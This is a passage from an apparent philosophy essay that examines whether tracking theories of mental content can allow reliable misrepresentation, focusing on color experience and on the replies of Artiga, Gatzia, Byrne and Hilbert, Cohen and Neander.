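Boghossian defends his conditional premise by imagining a planet called Dry Earth. People there seem to see a clear liquid in their rivers and taps, which they call "water", but it is a mirage. Their word can't express a compound concept, such as "clear, tasteless liquid found in rivers", because the externalists he has in mind hold that our concept of water is simple, and whether a concept has parts should depend on the thinker, not on what is in the rivers. It can't express a simple concept either, because nothing on Dry Earth determines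 which liquid such a concept would apply to. An externalist must therefore say that the word expresses no definite concept, and that anyone who has the concept of water lives in a world where water has existed. Since a person could work this out by reasoning, she could know that there has been water without checking.

Boghossian considers this absurd but does not say which of the two views to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, arguments of this type are one of the two main ways philosophers have argued that the views conflict.

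Mendelovici's argument has an extra premise because tracking theories allow some errors. She thinks this makes no important difference, since the premise can be moved into the conclusion, which becomes "either something is red, or my experiences of redness are defective in some way besides being false." It still seems odd to learn this from introspection and a theory of content. Unlike Boghossian, she does not object that the argument yields knowledge of the world without observation, and her complaint would be the same if every premise rested on observation.

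Boghossian also discusses Stephen Schiffer's suggestion to him that a person with a toothache could prove in the same way that teeth exist. He replies that she can learn from introspection only that she has a certain kind of pain, not that the pain is in a tooth, since someone with no teeth might feel the same. A tracking theorist could similarly say that people might learn from introspection that they are having a reddish experience, but not which property the experience represents.

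### Artiga's defense and Mendelovici's answer

Marc Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2013) defends teleological theories, Millikan's in particular, and first shows that they allow for a great deal of consistent error. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen, and fast-moving air across them triggers a state that makes the insect flee. Like a beaver's splash, this state can represent danger even though most of the alarms are probably false. Artiga thought this case fit Mendelovici's original definition, which required only that "most or all" of the relevant things lack the represented property. Mendelovici doubted this, since many different things cause false alarms, but she accepted his suggestion to require that all of the relevant things lack the property.

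Artiga also considers toads that grow up in a laboratory where the only dark moving things are food pellets. Such a toad would misrepresent the pellets as flies all its life. A whole population might make the same mistake for centuries, because selection needs time to change what a state represents. He gives the illusion with the disks as another example of reliable misrepresentation, but Mendelovici replies that people often represent that size accurately when they look at other things.

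Artiga agrees that teleological theories exclude the clean cases that remain, but he does not regard this as an objection. If a representation represents whatever explains its selection, then nothing can explain its selection without being what it represents. He calls this "just a different way of stating the theory".

Mendelovici answers that a theory can have an unacceptable consequence even if the consequence is obvious. Someone might hold that whatever he imagines is true. His theory implies that if he imagines that it will rain tomorrow, it will. He might call this implication trivial because, on his theory, "I imagine that it will rain" amounts to "it will rain", but that would not make it any more reasonable to forecast the weather by imagining it.

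Artiga also argues that scientists and philosophers often reason from what an animal represents to what once existed. Only about 0.1 percent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, and some researchers take this as evidence against the idea that people evolved to fear spiders. Similarly, critics of Fodor's view that most concepts are innate say that the concept of a carburetor cannot be innate, since carburetors did not exist when humans evolved. Mendelovici replies that both arguments are about usefulness. A fear of spiders would have brought little benefit if few spiders were dangerous, and a concept of carburetors would have been useless to Stone Age people. This seems the better reading, and neither argument assumes that a useful representation has to be accurate.

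Artiga's most important reply is that the first two premises of the argument about redness are scientific claims. Researchers have to find out what red experiences represent and which conditions led natural selection to favor them, so nobody can reach the argument's conclusion by reflection alone. If researchers found that color experiences had never tracked anything, a teleological theorist should conclude that these experiences are not representations, and so are not mistaken. Artiga admits that this view is unattractive, but it makes teleological theories compatible with there being no colors.

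Mendelovici points out that one can know that color vision is useful without knowing what it responds to. She also thinks introspection and psychological role show that color experiences represent something. If they did not, and people's concepts of color were equally empty, nobody could think that there are no colors, even though that claim would then be true. Artiga's suggestion also seems not to apply to the actual world, where color vision does respond to reflectances. A teleological theory is likely to imply that color experiences accurately represent these reflectances, not that they represent nothing.

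The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether people can know what they represent before they have a theory of content. Mendelovici notes that tracking theorists rely on such knowledge themselves when they discuss the disjunction problem. But some tracking theorists accept surprising contents. Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimus, some of which developed a liking for red light. Every morning they followed the light up a hill that glowed red, where their predators, the snorfs, could not follow. Millikan's theory implies that the state that responds to the light represents something like the absence of snorfs. Pietroski thought this was plainly wrong, but Millikan accepted it.

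### Does the second step beg the question?

An objection to a theory begs the question if it relies on a claim that only someone who already rejected the theory would accept. Mendelovici comes close to begging the question when she says it is immediately clear that clean cases are possible. A tracking theorist can reply that they only seem possible, just as water without hydrogen seemed possible before people knew any chemistry. The second step therefore depends on her two reasons, and the one about heaviness is weak.

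The argument about the existence of colors is better, but it cannot rest on a general rule against inferring that something exists from a representation of it. A paleontologist who finds fossil shells on a mountain infers that shellfish once lived there, and nobody thinks that theories of fossils go too far in allowing this. She has good evidence about how fossils form, and a tracking theorist needs similarly good evidence about how representations get their contents. David Bourget suggested to Mendelovici that a tracking theorist might not be entitled to the third premise before showing that colors exist. Mendelovici replies that, if so, philosophers accepted tracking theories on inadequate evidence. Their usual examples involve danger, insects and horses, which plainly exist, so they do not show that the theories also hold for properties whose existence is in doubt.

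One can put this point in terms of probability. Let T be a tracking theory, and let C be the conclusion that something is red. Since T and the first two premises together imply C,

P(T) ≤ P(C) + [1 − P(premises 1 and 2)].

Suppose a person is 95 percent sure that both premises are true but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that things have the redness they seem to have. She should then give the tracking theory a probability of at most 35 percent. This reasoning does not assume that the theory is false, so it does not beg the question.

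The companion argument assumes that "redness" means the same thing throughout. If redness is a reflectance, the conclusion is almost certainly true, and the formula gives her no reason to doubt the theory. If redness is the simple quality that tomatoes seem to have, the conclusion is doubtful, but the first premise is then that her experience represents this quality, which is close to the disputed third premise of the argument from color. The companion argument is therefore less independent of the argument from color than it first appears. Its advantage is that she needs only serious doubts that anything has edenic redness, not knowledge that nothing does.

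A tracking theorist might instead accept that clean cases are possible but deny that any actually occur. Mendelovici objects that tracking would then not be sufficient for representation, since a state in another possible world could track something in the right way without representing it. The theorist would also have to abandon the tracking theory if anyone found an actual case.

### Gatzia: color vision as an actual case

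Dimitria Gatzia argues in *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision* that color vision is a case of reliable misrepresentation. She first claims that the function of color vision is not to detect colors. She draws on later work by Kathleen Akins, who questions the familiar idea that the eye's cones provide color vision while its rods provide black-and-white vision. Like cones, rods respond more to some wavelengths than others, and their response peaks at about 498 nanometers. They cannot distinguish wavelengths because people have only one kind of rod. A receptor that absorbs 50 percent of the light at 500 nanometers and 10 percent at 600 will respond equally to 20 units of the first and 100 units of the second. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with another kind of receptor.

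Gatzia thinks rods and cones work together to make things visible. In the Purkinje shift, the eye becomes relatively more sensitive to short wavelengths as a room gets darker, so a blue object starts to look brighter than a red one. She also describes a mural by the artists Carnovsky with overlapping figures in different inks. Under red light, the yellow and magenta figures fade into the wall while the blue ones stand out as black. The inks, light and receptors together produce the contrast that determines what a viewer can see. Gatzia concludes that natural selection favored visual systems that separate objects from their backgrounds, whether or not they represent colors accurately.

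Mantis shrimps are another example. In experiments they were poor at telling colors apart, although researchers had expected them to have superb color vision because they have up to twelve kinds of light receptor, with sensitivities from about 300 to 720 nanometers. Gatzia suggests that their eyes evolved to detect polarized light, which the shrimps use to signal to one another.

This evidence does not show that color vision fails to track reflectances. A red berry usually stands out from green leaves because it reflects light differently, so a visual system could make the berry visible by responding to that difference. Byrne and Hilbert, whom Gatzia criticizes, claim only that detecting reflectances is one of color vision's several functions. The shrimps' poor performance is also compatible with their detecting a few broad bands of color.

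Gatzia's second claim is that the visual system cannot recover the properties of surfaces, because different combinations of surface and lighting can send the same light to the eye. A dark surface that reflects 20 percent of 100 units of light sends 20 units to the eye, and so does a pale surface that reflects 80 percent of 25 units. Many scientists think the brain resolves this ambiguity by estimating which combination is most probable, given how common different surfaces and lights are. Following Dale Purves and colleagues, Gatzia objects that animals have no access to these frequencies, because they never measure surfaces and lights separately.

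She prefers Purves's empirical ranking theory. On this view, evolution linked patterns of light on the retina to experiences by trial and error, keeping the links that led to useful behavior. How light or dark something looks depends on how often its pattern has occurred compared with others in the same context, and hue works similarly. The theory is meant to explain why the same square can look yellow against one background and green against another. Color experiences would then be consistent and useful without corresponding to any property of the things people see.

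However, an animal's visual system can depend on frequencies without the animal measuring them. Natural selection could favor a system that made good guesses about surfaces, just as it could favor the links in Purves's theory. Retinal images are also ambiguous about size and distance, as Gatzia notes, but people can usually pick up a cup. The cup's color also looks steady in different lighting, which suggests that the visual system gets some information about its reflectance.

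Even if Gatzia is right about how vision works, she needs another premise to show that color experiences are mistaken. A visual system that did not track colors might represent something else or nothing. Color experiences are errors only if they attribute colors that things lack, and her evidence about receptors and retinal images does not show that they do. Her account also differs from Mendelovici's clean example of reliable misrepresentation, in which color experiences are strongly connected to reflectances.

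Speech perception may provide another actual case. Dupre, in *Correspondence and Construction*, notes that English speakers often pronounce the last sound of "could" as a "b" in phrases like "could make more", because their lips are already closing for the "m". Listeners still hear a "d", which helps them recognize the word. This useful error does not meet Mendelovici's 2016 definition, because the same representation is accurate when someone says "could" slowly.

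Dupre's example of the name "Mitsubishi" fits the definition better. English speakers hear its first two syllables as "mit-su", and Japanese speakers hear them as "mi-tsu", because the two languages have different rules about where a syllable can begin. If the sound contains no boundary in either place, both groups consistently hear one that is not there, and hearing it helps them understand speech. But syllable boundaries might instead depend on the conventions of a language, and then each group could be right about how its own language divides the word.

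## Reply one: the tracked property is the content after all

Premise 3 of the argument from color is that BLUE does not represent a reflectance or anything else that color vision tracks. The most direct reply is that BLUE does represent a reflectance, but people cannot tell this by looking. Someone who knows no chemistry can think about water, and many philosophers hold that her thought is about H2O because that is what fills the lakes and rivers around her. Perhaps a person who sees a blue cup likewise represents a reflectance without knowing anything about its nature. Dretske and Tye identify colors with reflectances. So do Byrne and Hilbert, although they do not accept a tracking theory of content.

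### The charge of an intensional fallacy

Defenders of this reply can accuse Mendelovici of committing an intensional fallacy by inferring that blueness is not a reflectance from the fact that it does not seem to be one. A context is intensional, spelled with an "s", if replacing one name in it with another name for the same thing can make a true statement false. Statements about what people believe and how things look create such contexts.

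Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism redux*, discuss an argument of Matthen's that appears to commit the fallacy:

1. Tomatoes look to have the property red.
2. Red is reflectance type R.
3. Therefore, tomatoes look to have R.

Matthen thinks the conclusion is obviously false, because an untrained observer learns nothing about reflectance from color experience. Since the first step is true, he rejects the second. Byrne and Hilbert compare this with a puzzle about Gottlob, who believes that the morning star is visible. The morning star is Venus, but Gottlob may not know this, so he may not believe that Venus is visible. Nobody would conclude from this that the morning star is not Venus. Matthen therefore needs to explain why the same reasoning is any better for color.

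In *Physicalist Theories of Color*, Boghossian and Velleman (1991) reject the view that colors are physical properties of surfaces, but they concede that one objection to it is too simple. According to this "naive objection", people can tell an object's color by looking but cannot tell its molecular structure, so its color cannot be a feature of that structure. A physicalist can answer that people see a tabletop, which is a layer of molecules, without seeing it as one.

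Mendelovici and Bourget (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, give a version of the mismatch argument that avoids the fallacy. They compare redness with the disposition to reflect mainly light of about 650 nanometers, which they call EM650. Redness is vivid, striking, warm and "categorical", meaning it is not a disposition. EM650 is a disposition involving wavelengths. By Leibniz's law, identical things have all the same features, so redness is not EM650. The argument is valid because it concerns the features the two properties have, not those they seem to have.

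However, the fallacy can recur when we ask how anyone knows that redness has these features. "Vivid" and "striking" partly describe an effect on people, and the same thing can affect a person differently depending on how they think of it. Gottlob, for example, may find the morning star striking but have no interest in Venus. The claim that redness is not a disposition matters more, but the evidence for it is presumably that redness does not look like one. A tracking theorist can accept this and still hold that redness is a disposition.

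A similar argument about water is also valid, but its first premise is false. Before people knew about molecules, someone might have argued that water is continuous, that a collection of tiny particles has gaps, and that water is therefore not a collection of particles. Water looks continuous because the gaps are too small to see, and it is easy to confuse not seeing gaps with seeing that there are none. The philosopher David Armstrong illustrated this confusion with a stage trick in which a black cloth covers a woman's head in front of a black background. The audience does not see her head, and she seems to them to have none. Perhaps people likewise fail to see the complexity of a reflectance and so come to think that blueness is simple.

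This explanation covers only half of the mismatch. The limits of vision could explain why people who see a blue cup do not notice the structure of its reflectance. But they also notice a bluish quality that no description of the reflectance seems to include, and missing detail does not explain that. The water case does not raise this difficulty. People think of water as a clear, drinkable liquid, and being clear and being liquid are further properties of water. A theory of content can therefore explain how water seems to people by explaining how they represent these other properties. The cup's bluish quality, however, is the blueness itself rather than a further property that helps people recognize it.

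The comparison with water therefore shows that a reflectance could be the content of BLUE, but it does not show how the experience presents that reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert agree that anyone who thinks colors are physical has to explain this.

### Does the argument need revelation?

The reply would fail if color experience disclosed everything about the nature of colors, because a person who saw blue would then know whether it was a reflectance. Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* calls this idea "Revelation". It implies that anyone who has seen canary yellow in good light knows everything essential to being canary yellow. Johnston points out that Descartes denied Revelation when he compared visual sensations to what a blind man feels through his cane. The feelings in the man's hand are signs of what the cane touches, but they need not resemble it. Hilbert has called something very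 like Revelation "the fallacy of total information". Galen Strawson disagrees, holding that a property would not deserve to be called a color if vision left part of its nature hidden.

Byrne and Hilbert accept that Revelation is false if colors are reflectances. David Lewis, who also thought that colors are physical, rejected the similar claim that anyone who has an experience thereby knows its essence. Tracking theorists have no reason to grant Mendelovici such a strong premise, and she does not rely on it. Mendelovici and Bourget write that people can learn from introspection which contents they have, but that it "need not give us insight into their deep nature".

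The weakest claim they could make is that people can tell one content from another, but this would not be enough. Gottlob can tell that he is thinking about the morning star and not about the moon, and this does not show that the morning star is not Venus. The argument needs something in between:

| Claim about a person who sees blue | Would it show that blue is not a reflectance? |
|---|---|
| She knows everything essential to blue. | Yes, since she does not know that it is a reflectance. |
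| If blue seems to have a certain nature, it has that nature. | Yes, if blue seems not to be a disposition, rather than merely not seeming to be one. |
| She can tell that she is representing blue and not red. | No |

The middle claim is not true of representation in general. People once thought of the morning star as a star, but they were still thinking about a planet, Venus. A tracking theorist can similarly say that experience represents a reflectance and wrongly presents it as simple. Mendelovici could answer that people saw the planet in the sky and were thinking about it, whatever they believed about it. With color, people can judge what their experience represents only by the way blue seems. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but tracking theorists think a causal connection can determine content for BLUE just as it does for thoughts about Venus.

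A dialogue in another work by Bourget and Mendelovici, *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, makes the middle claim harder to defend. One character says that thinking about the singer Justin Bieber is a relation to Bieber himself, because that is how it seems. The other answers that it would seem the same if Bieber did not exist, so the appearance is no evidence for the view. The same test applies to blue. If the visual system represented a whole range of reflectances with a signal that had no parts for the separate wavelengths, blue would probably seem simple even if it was a reflectance. Its apparent simplicity is therefore weak evidence that it is something else. The bluish quality is better evidence, since nothing about representing a reflectance would lead one to expect it.

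Boghossian and Velleman suggest another objection that does not rely on Revelation. They object that people learn things about colors by sight that they could not learn if the physicalist were right, not that people cannot learn the physical nature of colors by sight. For example, a person who has seen red, orange and blue seems to know that these are three different properties and that red is more like orange than like blue. She would not know this if her experiences merely attached a different label to each kind of surface. Similarly, a postal worker who sorts parcels by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 cannot tell from the numbers which two destinations are closest together.

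Byrne and Hilbert can answer this because they think experience presents each color as a certain mixture of hue magnitudes. But they do not claim that tracking alone explains why experience presents colors this way.

### Modes of presentation

A mode of presentation is a way of representing something. Someone can think of Venus as the heavenly body that rises in the morning or as the one that appears in the evening, without realizing that they are the same. Mendelovici and Bourget cite Fodor as a tracking theorist who holds that people represent tracked properties under modes of presentation. A visual experience and a physics textbook might represent the same reflectance in different ways. That would explain why it took scientific work to discover what blue is, and why a person can know that a cup is blue without knowing its reflectance.

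To explain the bluish quality as well, a tracking theorist has to say what the visual mode of presentation is. Boghossian and Velleman give two main options. An experience might describe the color in a way that fits only that color, or it might refer to the color directly, as a name does, with little or no description.

They consider several possible descriptions. An experience might present a fire engine as sharing a property with ripe tomatoes and British phone booths. But seeing a fire engine does not seem to be about tomatoes, and many people who see red things have never heard of a phone booth. Tomatoes would also look trivially red, since every tomato shares its properties with tomatoes. The description "whatever causes people to see things as red" is circular. To know which property it attributes to the fire engine, one would already have to know what it is to see something as red,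 so the description attributes no particular property to anything.

A physicalist can avoid the circle by starting from a sensation that people can recognize without knowing what it represents. The experience might then present the fire engine as having the property that normally causes this sensation. However, Harman's Eloise does not seem to notice a sensation and then attribute its unknown cause to the leaves. Frank Jackson's proposal is closer to the Venus example. He thinks experience represents red as the property that plays a certain role, and he describes the role neutrally enough that a physical property could turn out to play it. Byrne and Hilbert do not think color experience has this neutral content. Chalmers's objection to treating redness as an unspecified property also applies here.

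Direct reference avoids these difficulties. Boghossian and Velleman compare a sensation that refers directly to a number in a paint-by-numbers picture, which assigns a color to an area without describing the color. Matthen, in *Color Experience*, similarly proposes that color experiences denote properties and attribute them to the things people see. Matthen does not think that colors are reflectances, so one can accept this model without thinking so either.

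Mendelovici and Bourget object that modes of presentation seem to fully explain content as people ordinarily understand it, which threatens to leave the tracked property with no explanatory role. If the mode of presentation includes the bluish quality, the person represents that quality, and a tracking theorist still has to explain how. If the mode is only a label, it can explain why she does not recognize the reflectance, but not why the cup looks bluish to her.

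A tracking theorist can reply that the reflectance determines whether the experience is accurate and explains why color vision is useful. People find their blue cars because BLUE responds to a real feature of the paint. But both sides accept that BLUE tracks the paint's reflectance, and that alone explains why people find their cars. Calling the reflectance the content of the experience does not improve the explanation. It does provide a standard of accuracy, but part of the dispute is whether that standard is right.

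Some physicalists use a similar strategy to defend the view that conscious experiences are brain states. They argue that we have two ways of thinking about the same state, and that these work so differently that the state seems to be two things. Mendelovici and Bourget think this is a better reply to the usual arguments against physicalism than to their own argument. The usual arguments start from the fact that nobody can work out what experiences are like from physical facts alone, and having two ways of thinking about one thing might explain that. But it could not explain how one property could both be and not be a disposition. This is correct, but it supports their argument only if we already know that redness is not a disposition.

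### Nonconceptual content

Tye replies that color experience represents its content nonconceptually, so a person can have the experience without a concept of what it represents. People can see many more shades than they have concepts for. Someone might see that a cup is blue421 but be unable to tell the next day whether another cup has that shade or a very similar one. Bourget and Mendelovici say that Tye has no precise account of the difference between conceptual and nonconceptual content, but seems to connect having a concept of a property with being able to pick it out on different occasions. For Dretske, nonconceptual contents are the contents of innate representations. Tye and Dretske add that a conscious experience has to be "poised", or ready to influence a person's beliefs.

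This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a small child cannot represent reflectances because she has no concept of a wavelength. She can see the shape of a twelve-sided coin without the concept of a dodecagon. But Mendelovici and Bourget raise a different problem. They do not see how such an unfamiliar content could become the familiar blue quality just because a person needs no concept of a reflectance.

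The example of the coin supports them. Although the child has no concept of a dodecagon, the coin's shape is apparent in how it looks to her. She could trace its edge or draw it, and once she learned to count, she could count its twelve sides. Nothing in how a blue cup looks would help her draw its reflectance curve, even after she learned what such a curve was. Both experiences are nonconceptual, so being nonconceptual cannot be why the reflectance is so much harder to recognize than the shape. Byrne and Hilbert likewise doubt that the distinction between conceptual and nonconceptual content matters much to the debate about whether things are colored.

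Tye and Dretske face a further difficulty because they want to explain phenomenal character in terms of content. On their theories, all conscious experiences represent in the same nonconceptual, poised manner. The difference between a reddish experience and a bluish one must therefore come entirely from the properties they represent. If those properties are reflectances, it must come from a difference between two reflectances. Tye and Dretske cannot explain it by giving each color its own mode of presentation, because phenomenal character would then depend on something other than content. Lycan allows each of the senses its own manner of representing, but this does not explain the difference either, since red and blue are both experienced through vision.

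### Why seeing blue yields no beliefs about reflectance

Tracking theorists can give a better reply to the test of psychological role. People cannot infer anything about a cup's reflectance from seeing that it is blue, but what they can infer from a representation depends on its form as well as its content. Suppose a warehouse clerk knows his chemicals only by the numbers on their drums, and number 7 is sodium. His note "Move 7 to the back" is about sodium, but he cannot infer from it that the drum's contents react violently with water.

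Fodor and many cognitive scientists think that mental processes work by responding to the form of mental symbols. If the mental symbol BLUE has no parts that stand for separate wavelengths, then no process can extract information about those wavelengths from it. A visual representation of a square tile presumably does have parts that stand for its sides and corners, which would explain why people can draw conclusions about its shape. A tracking theorist can therefore explain this difference between shape and color while holding that people represent both by tracking them.

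Mendelovici and Bourget also say that color experiences do not cause beliefs about reflectances, or thoughts about representing them. They assume that the belief that the cup is blue is not about a reflectance. A tracking theorist who applies the same theory to the concept of blue will say that the belief is about a reflectance, even if the believer does not know this. The test cannot settle the dispute without an independent way to find out what the belief is about.

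How people use color words does not settle what color experiences represent either. Boghossian and Velleman imagine that red experiences attribute a property that nothing has. If "red" stood for that property, it would always be false to call something red. Speakers who wanted to say true things might gradually come to use the word for whatever physical property red-looking things have in common. The word could then stand for a reflectance even though the experience represented something else.

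Better evidence might come from how people correct themselves, though this evidence is mixed. A driver who applies HORSE to a cow on a dark night will withdraw the judgment when she gets closer, which suggests that HORSE represents only horses. Most people who learn that a cup has a certain reflectance, and that physicists have found no simple blue quality in it, go on calling the cup blue, which fits the view that they were representing a reflectance all along. But Byrne and Hilbert, who think that objects have colors and that these colors are physical, acknowledge that they are probably in the minority, at least among color scientists, and that textbooks often deny that objects are colored. Color scientists know a great deal about reflectances, so if they conclude that tomatoes are not red, they probably take redness to be something other than a reflectance.

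### What each side has to accept

The reply from hidden natures makes tracking theories harder to refute, but it also makes rival theories harder for tracking theorists to refute. They rejected the crude causal theory because people know that HORSE does not mean *horse or cow on a dark night*. A defender of that theory could now say that HORSE does have this content, under a mode of presentation that hides the part about cows. Tracking theorists need a reason to trust what people know about HORSE but not what they seem to know about BLUE. They could say that people are good at telling which things a representation applies to and bad at telling what those things have in common. This is reasonable and fits the way the driver corrects herself, but it means that theorists can use what people know about their own thoughts to test only part of what a theory of content implies.

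Defenders of this reply also need a reason to believe that blueness is a reflectance. Mendelovici and Bourget see little reason to believe this except to save the tracking theory, and they say that one can save any theory by supposing that people are mistaken whenever they seem to have evidence against it. Pautz thinks this goes too far, because experiences of shape seem to match the shapes they track. Byrne and Hilbert's work also suggests that it goes too far, since they argue that blueness is a reflectance without assuming any reductive theory of content. They start from how scientists explain visual illusions. In the Zöllner illusion, parallel lines look tilted because short slanting strokes cross them. Scientists ask why the visual system gets the angle of the lines wrong, which assumes that it is estimating a property of the lines. One can then ask which property of surfaces it estimates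 in color vision, and a type of reflectance is a plausible answer.

Byrne and Hilbert admit that they cannot complete the case for this answer without a naturalistic theory of content. A tracking theorist would be arguing in a circle if they completed the case with a tracking theory and then used the identity to defend that theory against the mismatch argument. The two views fit well together, but each needs independent support.

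Mendelovici's position also has drawbacks. If BLUE represents edenic blue and nothing has edenic blue, then every experience of a blue thing is inaccurate. On the reflectance view, most color experiences are accurate, and the mistake is to think that blue could not be a reflectance. This makes it somewhat awkward for Mendelovici and Bourget to complain that their opponents suppose too many errors. Mendelovici can reply that mistakes about color are useful and harmless, and that she did not invent them to save a theory, because they follow from how colors seem and what physicists have found in surfaces.

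This defense relies heavily on how colors seem. Mendelovici has to claim that introspection reveals a positive quality in the content of BLUE that no reflectance has. Someone who thinks this quality is the reflectance will reject that claim, and looking at the cup again will not change his mind. The argument from similarities is more useful against him because it does not depend on how he describes blueness.

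## Reply two: tracking theories that change what is tracked or add internal structure

A tracking theorist can also accept premise 3, that BLUE represents something like a simple quality, and revise another part of the argument from color. Some philosophers reject premise 2 because they think surfaces have such qualities, or that colors involve the people who see them. Others hold that a state's content depends on its internal structure as well as on what it tracks, so their theories no longer make the prediction in premise 1.

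### Surfaces that really have simple colors

Color primitivism is the view that colors are simple properties, distinct from reflectances, dispositions and the other properties that scientists describe. In *Color Primitivism*, Byrne and Hilbert (2007) distinguish a realist version, on which lemons and cucumbers have such colors, from an eliminativist version, on which nothing does. A tracking theorist needs the realist version. If a cup has edenic blue and BLUE tracks it, BLUE tracks exactly the property the cup seems to have.

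Byrne and Hilbert reject realist primitivism, but they see its appeal. Realist primitivists don't have to explain how visual systems evolved to represent properties that nothing has, as someone who thinks that nothing is colored must. They also avoid identifying colors with reflectances or dispositions, which seems to leave out the qualitative nature of colors.

But the cup also has a reflectance, which seems enough to explain the light it sends to the eye and therefore why BLUE occurs. If edenic blue has no effects, it is hard to see how BLUE could track it. C. L. Hardin presented this as a dilemma. If primitive colors affected light, physicists should be able to detect them, and a physical theory that left them out would be incomplete. If they did not affect light, they could make no difference to what people believe about colors.

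Byrne and Hilbert think that such arguments prove too much. Biologists and economists also study properties that depend on more basic physical ones, and few people conclude that these properties have no effects. The same reasoning would even count against reflectance types, since a lemon's specific reflectance is enough to explain why it looks yellow. A more general property can also give a better explanation. If a car's tires overheated at a pressure of 15 psi but would have overheated at any pressure below 20, the best explanation is that the pressure was below 20. Likewise, the lemon would have looked yellow with a somewhat different reflectance as long as it was still yellow, so it is reasonable to say that it looks yellow because it is yellow.

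But this defense works equally well for someone who identifies yellowness with a reflectance type. For a tire, having a pressure below 20 psi is nothing beyond having some particular pressure in that range. The tracking theorist therefore still has to explain why a state represents primitive yellowness rather than the reflectance type that always occurs with it. A primitivist might say that a color has some of the causal powers of the reflectance it depends on, just as having a square side gives a thing only some of the powers of a cube. That would give colors a causal role without changing physics. But it picks out a color by its effects, and does not explain why the property with those effects is the simple quality that people seem to see.

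Primitivists also have to explain why the two properties always occur together. One answer is that a law of nature connects them, and that this law could have been different. Byrne and Hilbert imagine Permuted Earth, a physical copy of Earth with different laws of this kind, where cucumbers are pink, grass is yellow, dollar bills are blue and jade is purple. The inhabitants have the same eyes and brains as people on Earth, so they group these things together by sight and cannot pick out the pink ones. Evolution would have produced the same visual systems whatever the laws about color were, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the colors of things on Earth matched the way human vision sorts them. On a tracking theory, what people represent would also depend on this coincidence, because the state that cucumbers cause on Permuted Earth does not track any single color.

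The other answer is that the connection is necessary, so that nothing could have had a cucumber's reflectance without being green. Byrne and Hilbert reply that this removes the main reason for being a primitivist, which they take to be that a thing's color and its reflectance seem able to vary independently. But the mismatch argument provides a different reason. Someone can think that blueness is a simple quality, unlike any reflectance, and that certain reflectances guarantee it. She then has to accept a necessary connection between two very different properties without being able to explain it.

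Animals with different eyes raise another difficulty for the primitivist. Goldfish have cones that respond to near-ultraviolet light, so they can distinguish some objects that look identical to people. If the primitivist says that goldfish see additional colors, she has to explain what makes these properties colors without appealing to reflectance, which a physicalist could do. If she says that goldfish make mistakes, or do not see colors at all, she has to explain why humans are the species that gets colors right.

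Primitivism also does not help with perceivers who respond differently to the same thing. In Chalmers's example, the same apple causes reddish experiences in one community and greenish ones in another. Byrne and Hilbert reply on the primitivist's behalf that this description leaves out the apple's primitive color. If the apple is red, the first community sees it correctly. A tracking theorist cannot easily say this, because if both communities' states track the apple's redness, both represent redness and neither is wrong. If a square has one primitive color and both Maxwell's and Mabel's visual states track it, tracking does not explain why the square looks orange to him and red to her.

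### Colors that involve the perceiver

Relational theories of color are well suited to such cases. According to the simplest, dispositionalism, a thing is red for a person in certain conditions if it is disposed to look red to that person in those conditions. The square can then be orange for Maxwell and red for Mabel, and both can see it accurately.

Cohen (2007) argues for a relational view in *Color, Variation, and the Appeal to Essences*, based on actual differences in color vision. A chip may look pure green to Fred but not to others who see it in the same conditions. If the chip's color doesn't depend on perceivers, at most one of these experiences is correct, and Cohen doubts that anything could make that one correct. Byrne and Hilbert compare the observers to slightly inaccurate thermometers that read 69, 70 and 71 °F. One observer may be right even if none of them can tell who it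 is. Cohen replies that the observers might instead be like people who disagree about whether a joke is funny, where there may be no further fact that makes one side right.

Cohen looks at what people infer to decide between the two comparisons. Before anyone knew what temperature was, people expected things at the same temperature to have similar effects, such as melting ice. This suggests they thought such things shared a hidden nature. People do not expect funny things to share a hidden nature, and Cohen thinks the same is true of red things. This is some evidence against identifying colors with reflectances. But edenic colors would have no hidden nature either, so this evidence does not favor relational colors over edenic ones.

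The main objection to relational theories is that colors do not look relational. Mendelovici makes this objection, and Colin McGinn says that people see a color as being entirely on the object, not as something between the object and themselves. Cohen (2009), in *The Red and the Real*, replies that a single glance cannot reveal whether a property is relational. Physicists had to compare velocities in different frames of reference to discover that velocity is relative to a frame; they did not discover it by looking at moving things. The colors on the back of a compact disc seem to depend on the viewer's position only because she sees them change when she moves her head. The color of a cup also varies with the observer and the conditions, but one person rarely gets to compare these variations.

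Cohen supports this with an example from Sydney Shoemaker, who also thinks that experiences represent properties that involve perceivers. How heavy a thing is depends on gravity and on the strength of the person lifting it. Since neither changes much in ordinary life, a person might think that heaviness belongs to the object alone. Cohen and Mendelovici agree that lifting something does not reveal this dependence. Cohen concludes that the feeling of heaviness leaves open whether heaviness is relational, but Mendelovici suggests that the feeling might represent an intrinsic property, in which case it would be mistaken.

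Cohen is right that not looking relational is different from looking nonrelational. But his comparisons require several observers, controlled conditions and some reasoning. They could show that colors are relational without showing that a single experience of a blue cup presents a relation. A relationalist can say that BLUE represents a relation without presenting it as one. She then relies on blue having a hidden nature, as reflectance theorists do, and she also has to explain the bluish quality.

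Cohen has a better answer to McGinn's related objection that dispositions are invisible. McGinn says that people can see sugar dissolve but cannot see its solubility. Cohen points out that solubility manifests in dissolving, while the disposition to look red manifests in a visual experience. If attending to a tomato's redness causes a person to have an experience that represents the tomato as red, she sees its redness, even if redness is a disposition.

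Cohen can use the idea of an experience that represents redness because he is giving a theory of color, but a tracking theorist can't, because her theory is meant to explain that idea. She could avoid the circularity by saying that BLUE tracks the disposition to cause BLUE, where BLUE is a type of brain state. But then anything that caused BLUE would have the property that BLUE represents, at least in those circumstances, and mistakes would be impossible, as they are on the crude causal theory. She could allow for error by referring to normal viewers in normal light. But the content of BLUE would still be a disposition to affect brains, which is no more like the blueness of a cup than a reflectance is.

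### Neander's theory: causal functions and analog systems

Karen Neander keeps reflectances as the tracked properties but lets the relations among internal states help determine what some of those states represent. As Mendelovici and Bourget set it out, her theory of the content of a perceptual representation R has three parts:

1. The causal clause: if R comes from a system that has the function of producing R in response to C, then R represents C.
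2. The analog clause: some systems have the function of responding to a range of external things with states that are analogs of them. If R comes from such a system, it represents whichever of those things it is an analog of.
3. The distality principle: if either clause yields several contents, R represents only the one furthest back in the causal chain.

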